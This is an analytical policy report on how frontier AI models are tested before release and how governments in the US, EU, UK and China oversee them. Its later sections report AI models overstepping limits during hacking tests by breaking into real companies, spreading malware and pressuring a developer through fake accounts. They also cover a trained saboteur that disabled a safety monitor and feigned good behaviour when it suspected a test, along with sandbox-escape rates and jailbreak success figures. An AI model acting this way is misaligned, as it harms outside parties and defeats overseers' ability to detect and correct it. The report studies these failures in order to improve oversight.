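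Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. They also use two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The other contains legitimate questions, often on sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. This limit stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything difficult.

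A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the technical document on 1 November 2025 and keeps its method of question banks and pass rates. It is formally a recommended standard, but developers use it to prepare the assessments they submit to regulators.

The numbers make compliance easy to check, and a developer cannot argue afterwards that 88% was good enough. But a model can pass overall while failing badly on a few risks. If a sample of 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32, and a model could fail every question on three of them and still pass. The test also measures the content of a model's answers more than its abilities. A model that could break into a well-defended network might pass easily, because none of the questions test that ability.

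### One model's tests: Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows what a large developer does under the EU and Californian rules. Both names refer to the same set of weights. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed. The table lists a selection of the evaluations, most of which Anthropic ran itself.

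| Test | Version | Testers | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning of biological and chemical attacks | Mostly an earlier snapshot trained without refusals | Specialists inside and outside Anthropic | Each expert rated the model's help from 0 to 4 |
| Defending a crop against an engineered disease | Mostly the same earlier snapshot | Frontier Design Group, with five biologists paired with AI specialists | 16 hours |
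| Designing RNA sequences | Final Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, with Dyno Therapeutics grading | Eight attempts, each with a two-hour limit on tool use |
| Automating AI research | Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible | METR | 10 business days of access |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | Anthropic | 41 flaws, with five trials on each |

Anthropic had two thresholds in biology. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached it and kept the safeguards for that level. A model reaches the upper one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The biology specialists gave the model's help a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist,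 and a third gave it 0. No expert rated it equal to a world leader in the field, and Anthropic concluded that it fell short of the upper threshold.

The crop exercise, a harmless stand-in for weapons work, tested whether biologists without specialist knowledge could use the model to match specialists. They largely did. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

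METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview) and added a few tests of its own. It found that the model was probably more capable than any public model at the time, but still below experts in research judgement, and probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR called the assessment preliminary and noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

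### How much time outside testers get

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the 20 that the EU Code gives as an example. The Code does not make 20 days a strict minimum, and an evaluator that already knows a developer's earlier models can work faster. But an evaluator with two weeks will mostly run tests it has already built, because designing and debugging new ones takes time.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing for some models to days, after about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. Later in 2025, METR had three weeks, or about 15 business days, with GPT-5. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the practices of eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the Code's terms for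 outside evaluators. Across the industry, outside reviewers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

These periods are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-4 figure covers a whole testing programme, while METR's figures cover one evaluator's work, which for Mythos 5.1 covered one kind of risk. METR had less time with a leading model in 2026 than with GPT-5 a year earlier, but the figures are not enough to establish that outside testing is getting steadily shorter.

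### What makes a test rigorous

Test results are most useful when they come from the version customers will get. Anthropic had a good reason to depart from this in biology, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly however much it knows. Anthropic therefore used the earlier snapshot for the expert exercises and several automated tests. It considers that snapshot representative, but suspects that some of the weaknesses the experts saw were more pronounced in it than in the final model. Those weaknesses were part of the case for placing Mythos 5.1 below the upper threshold, and Anthropic acknowledges that this possible difference modestly lowers its confidence. The card is also inconsistent about which snapshot was tested, because its summary of findings attributes all the evaluations to the final one.

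Outsiders who can test only the public version face the opposite problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate the earlier Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers learn little this way about what someone could do after defeating the safeguards. A thorough assessment covers the model with and without its safeguards and clearly labels which version produced each result.

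Testers also have to attack the model hard enough, and in ways the developer has not trained it to resist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a useful precaution. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers that write jailbreaks, so a test using the same attackers might show only that the model has learned to resist them. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It ran these tests without the product's additional filters, so they measure how well the model resists jailbreaks on its own.

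Developers can make simple mistakes even when they put more effort into testing. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. Reproducibility matters because repeating a test can reveal such mistakes, but a developer in a hurry to launch has little time to repeat its tests.

An evaluator's independence depends on what it can check as well as who pays it. METR belongs to neither Anthropic nor its investors, but most of METR's evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic. METR's assessment is still more credible than Anthropic's account alone, because METR could question the staff and compare their answers with its own tests. An evaluator with longer access could have relied less on the company's figures.

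A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer decides beforehand what it will do when a model crosses it. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish strong models from one another and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern the test's design, which Anthropic could have judged before seeing the score. If a company can set aside an unwelcome result in this way, its threshold does not commit it to act.

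The biology results are easier to defend. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on the RNA design task, which was Anthropic's threshold for notable ability. Anthropic considers such design skill necessary but not sufficient for the most serious danger, so passing the threshold did not settle whether the model posed that danger. The final judgement rested on the experts' view of the model's originality and strategic sense, for which there is no reliable numerical test.

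A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI found that Astra had reached "Critical", the threshold in its framework for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The EU Code also allows this if the developer reassesses the risks and finds them acceptable. The decision then depends more on how well the safeguards work than on how dangerous the model is, so the safeguard tests need at least as much time and outside scrutiny as the capability tests.

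## Government access to unreleased models and power to stop a release

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, so they can look for dangers in an unreleased model that a private evaluator is poorly placed to judge. Their powers after the test vary. British officials can tell the developer what they found and hope for changes. The European Commission can order a model off the market but does not approve releases in advance. American officials had no formal say over releases at the start of 2026, but by early July they had caused one company to withdraw two models and another to postpone a general launch.

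### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, and other leading developers had joined by May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had already done.

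These agreements let CAISI's staff tell a developer about problems before a model is released. The developer does not have to wait for the test results or act on them, though few companies would want to release a model after officials had warned against it.

### The executive order of 2 June

By spring 2026 some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. President Trump pulled one draft order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the requested period of access to unreleased models from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

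Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The agency's director sets the threshold using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

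The 30 days therefore come before an early-access release, which may be weeks before the public launch, so officials get access to the model before the first customers do.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms. Because the order creates no rights enforceable in court, a developer could not use it to sue if officials held up a model for more than thirty days.

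The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this disclaimer and contrasts what it calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's cooperation with companies.

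### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Such controls normally require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, possibly because the operator of a public chatbot cannot easily check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

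Commentators disagreed about the motive. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the measure to security fears. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also suggested a grudge, because Anthropic had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude and the government had responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk. Both explanations could be true, since officials can worry about a model and also be harsher on a company they dislike. Other developers now knew that the government could take a commercial model off the market without a licensing law.

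Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI described the partners as companies "whose participation has been shared with the government", while RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, described them as vetted by the government. Vetting would let officials decide who gets the model, whereas OpenAI's wording may mean only that they were kept informed. OpenAI also objected to making this kind of access process "the long-term default".

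On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

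### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, and they finished on time, on 1 August. The White House announced this two days later without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lawmakers had already attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

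Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a freedom-of-information request in August for details of the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. The group sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, and the group has asked for a preliminary injunction. Because the case is about disclosure, a win would make documents public but would not in itself restrict what officials may ask of developers.

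A week later, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had previewed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this favours the biggest companies. A company that knows the threshold can plan its training, safeguards and launch date around it, while a smaller rival may learn only at the last moment that its model qualifies.

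The disadvantage may be smaller for open-source developers than the letter implies, because Allen says the framework covers models whose code is not public. But those developers cannot check this or know whether a later version will include them. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

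Keeping the NSA's test problems secret is justified, because developers who saw them could train on them, and the problems might also help attackers. These are much weaker reasons to withhold the procedure, the list of participants or the legal basis. The EU publishes the equivalent rules in full.

### The autumn accord and the task force

In late September the administration added a second executive order and an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

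The tone changed within a fortnight, after Anthropic told the government that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. On 9 October the new White House task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement included no penalty for failing to report. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but such memoranda are usually not binding contracts.

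The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". If its recommendations follow that list, federal review could expand well beyond hacking.

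### The argument that this is licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps taken in 2026 together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. OpenAI held back its general release until the government cleared it, and what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier showed what could happen to a company that refused. Critics on the right reached a similar view. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation had predicted when Trump signed the June order that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary preapproval, and considered the prediction confirmed by 26 June.

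The administration says that developers take part voluntarily, that the order explicitly rules out licensing, and that officials work with companies to protect the country from cyberattacks. Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI described its limited launch as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. Both June interventions also came before the framework was finished, so they show what the government could do without it but little about how it operates now.

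The critics are right about the effect in June and July, when two companies needed official approval before the public could use their best models. "Licensing" may even be too generous a term, because a licensing agency normally has published criteria, an application procedure, and a duty to give reasons that a court can review. Transformer called the June action "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

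The lack of rules also makes abuse easier. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can demand concessions, at first for the public good and later to control what models may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the other. Neither gives an example of such abuse, but secrecy would make it hard to detect.

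Another article in Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly stop any permit system that lacked a basis in statute. That is probably true of a formal permit requirement, which the administration has avoided. Export controls, however, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency action, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. When a developer agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there may be no order to challenge.

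The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to make that power conditional on mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### Why a review without a veto depends on the agency's staff

Under the June order, a developer may release its model when the agreed access period ends, regardless of what testers find. Officials relying on the order alone can influence the release only through what they can show the developer by then.

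Suppose a model can combine several minor software flaws to take over a company's network. An experienced team with realistic test networks might discover this in the first week, reproduce it in the second and spend the rest of the month helping the developer fix it. A weaker team might lose two weeks to technical problems, run a standard set of questions and report nothing unusual. Both reviews would meet the terms of the order, and after the weaker team's review the developer could tell customers that the government had tested the model.

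In an approval system, a model can't be released until officials decide, so a shortage of staff delays releases. Companies complain, and legislators soon hear about the shortage. If officials instead have a deadline and no veto, models are released on time and the shortage stays hidden until something goes wrong.

Reviewing models before release could require several government teams. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU Code's example of 20. If six companies each submitted four models a year, and each review occupied one team for 20 working days, the reviews would take 480 team-days a year. A team works roughly 230 days a year, so the government would need three teams, and more if several companies launched at once.

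The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, and the doubts are mostly about the rest of the government. In early October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, had no visible part in the task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It was still missing a month later, and experts warned that without it the task force could stumble when working with the operators of those services (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The June order had given CISA a role in designing the framework, so its absence from the task force is a step backwards.

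Staff quality matters even more if officials can fall back on export controls. Besides letting a harmful model out by missing a danger, they could now take a safe one away from its users over a false alarm. Outsiders cannot check for either error while the benchmark and its scores are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a secret review of the models.

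### Three bills in Congress

The first article in Just Security calls the NSA's benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but says the administration has undermined it by refusing to make review binding. Some developers also want a law. OpenAI called the June order "an important step forward" and argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder, a news site, attributed this position to business interests as well as real concern, since mandatory review would favour large, well-funded companies. Anthropic has likewise argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

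Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, to test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The FRONTIER Act (HR 9925) followed in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require testing and impose obligations on large frontier developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a short entry in a database of technology laws. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web described its main terms.

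| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Department of Energy, with some outside assessment | Independent evaluators, judging by the bill's title | Evaluators, who would need no licence |
| Deadline | The programme must start within 90 days of enactment; individual tests have no time limit | Not specified in the database entry | Not reported |
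| Who decides on release | The developer, once it has complied with the programme | Not specified in the database entry | The developer, unless a court blocks the model |
| Standard | No pass mark | Not specified in the database entry | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Not specified in the database entry | Not reported |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar a developer from deploying a model unless it took part in the programme and gave the department what it asked for, which could include the weights. But the bill does not say that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could argue that it was free to deploy the model despite alarming results. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and that plan could propose licensing.

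The bill would also cover most limited releases. It defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a preview for one outside customer counts. Because the tests have no time limit, a slow department could delay a preview as well as a finished product.

Anthropic's draft presumes the opposite, that a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. This would protect developers from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June, and would require an official with a political motive to defend the decision in public or at least before a court.

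The word "imminent" is the weak point, because a newly released model typically does harm through some later user whom nobody can yet identify. The government might have strong evidence that a model could help to make a weapon and still fail to show that anyone was about to use it. It would also need access to the model and capable testers before the launch to prepare its case in time. If evaluators need no licence, a developer may also be able to pick a lenient evaluator.

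Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called the wording on this "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### The next Congress

These proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will then control the committees that schedule hearings. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, so Congress may obtain the framework before Protect Democracy does.

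The new Congress has not yet met, so its members have stated intentions but introduced no bills. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders in September to ban superintelligent AI, says a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the coming session. That ban would restrict what companies may develop, which a testing duty does not. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the June interventions and a statute that sets a clear process for frontier models. It treats the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a statute. Any such law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The task force's deadline is in February, so the administration may present its own plan while the committees are still getting organized.

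### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has the clearest legal power of any Western authority to remove a general-purpose model from the market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models through a sequence of measures set out in the Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover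 or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers are mostly useful after a model is on the market, because a developer can release it without the Commission's approval and could argue that the Act does not let officials test a prototype. Withdrawal still works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it achieves much less for an open-weight model because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

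The NSA, by comparison, may see a model a month before any customer but has no power under the June order to stop the release. Combining the American timing with the European powers would come close to the release gate Belfield describes. The Commission would need more testers to run such a gate, and its handling of the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents will be an early sign of how well it can use its existing powers.

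### Britain's voluntary access and the American request

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by agreement with their developers, so its access before release depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American. In 2026 that access turned out to depend on the American government as well. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the decision. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had yet responded to requests for comment when Reuters published its account (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, Straits Times, 2026).

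Washington asked developers to stop giving AISI early access, which several had been doing. An American company that refused risked the treatment Anthropic had received in June, whereas British law did not require companies to give AISI access.

The reversal did not settle how the American framework treats foreign testers. Two days after the Telegraph's report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the scheme, but only the framework's text could answer the question. If the framework does restrict sharing, AISI might get a model only after the NSA had finished with it, or after the first American partners had started using it.

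## What pre-release tests find and what they miss

A legal duty to test protects people only if the tests find dangers while the developer can still act on them. Testers have recently done this well for hacking, where they can check whether a model broke into its target. They have done worse at predicting misalignment, because they have to guess which situations will trigger it.

### Dangers found before release

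AISI made the clearest recent measurement of a dangerous ability when it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than AISI's earlier simulation of a small company and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

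| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier simulations. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be almost as worrying when an attempt costs $168.

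AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Staff at a real company might well notice an intruder who needed 15 hours. Even so, the test gave outside support to OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, roughly a week before the launch, and published its findings on 1 December, when customers already had the model.

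Test results led to a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards before releasing it in September. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws on its own and broke out of a browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the underlying machine, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks better and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

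That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of attempts still succeed. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. OpenAI therefore also depends on monitoring to catch people who keep trying. Anthropic had responded more strongly in April by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release, as Delaney and colleagues describe.

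### An audit with planted saboteurs

Testing for misalignment is harder because there is no network to break into and no obvious sign of success. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audit would detect a model that was working against the company. To make three such models, they told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and collected its answers. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private planning from the records and trained the model on the rest, so that it learned to sabotage without being told to. For comparison, they included two models with no sabotage training.

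An automated auditor, itself an AI system, put the five models through about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who performs the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the results and say which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. He said he would try hard to block the broad release of each saboteur. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and responded by making its detection functions return nothing.

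The automated auditor on its own identified only one of the three. It usually flagged individual incriminating conversations correctly, but its overall summary and average scores obscured them because they also covered thousands of other conversations, many with milder faults. Bowman found the incriminating ones by reading the conversations with the worst scores. If a law accepted average scores as proof of testing, a danger could therefore go unnoticed even though it appeared in the developer's own records.

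The study is good evidence that an audit can catch a model that sabotages work carelessly. The models had not learned to hide their sabotage, and it spread into coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, since no single conversation would reveal it. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which their automated auditor did not do effectively.

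### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 some security tests harmed outsiders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that included an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins found in a search of the company's own records. Anthropic later found a fourth that the search had missed. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

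Anthropic's four incidents all began with the same kind of exercise, built by the same outside partner. The model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer system. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model could attack. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that would have limited hacking.

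Anthropic describes what followed. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into a third party's system.

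Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it withdrew that explanation and faulted the models for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. Both accounts are partly right, since a properly sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins, and better-behaved models would have stopped at the first clear sign that a company was real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goal beyond the exercise.

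Not all testers sealed the test environment by default. When AISI tested Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, as was then standard in its hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

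These incidents are relevant to the design of a testing duty as well as to the European Commission's inquiries. A thorough hacking test gives a capable model good tools, plenty of time and few safeguards, and a containment mistake does the most damage under those conditions. A law that required such tests without setting rules for the test environment would increase the danger. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, but they also block so much legitimate test activity that testers cannot leave them on. It now uses monitors designed to stop attempts to leave the test environment, and it sets security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR is investigating the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

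### Situations the tests left out

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. Similarly, OpenAI ran many tests before releasing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but none specifically for flattery.

The overall frequency of a fault can therefore be misleading. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and found the three incidents in six runs, or about one record in 23,500. The rate was low mainly because the circumstances seldom came together. When Anthropic rebuilt a similar exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure probably overstates the rate in any fixed environment, because the automated auditor running the simulation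 tried to provoke bad behaviour. But a developer that had seen only the one-in-23,500 figure would have badly misjudged what the model would do under those conditions.

Short tests would also have missed some of this behaviour. Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions against its intended target before turning to the real company. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Single questions, or tasks that take a few minutes, give a model no chance to get stuck and look for a way round its limits.

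A good result in one kind of test may not carry over to another, either. Anthropic compared its models on the rebuilt hacking exercise and on ordinary software tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox, a sealed area that a model is supposed to stay in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
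|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise but was the worst of all the models at staying in the sandbox, which Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave. Running only one of the two tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model was safer. Anthropic advises against reading much into the exact ranking because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

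### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. For example, an employee pressed one of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues to release another model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur wondered whether this was a test and noted that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who could see only the refusal would have marked it as good behaviour.

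A model that decides nothing around it is real may instead behave worse, because it sees no victim. In every run of the rebuilt hacking exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it stated that something in the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 also did harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation, though they reached that conclusion less often.

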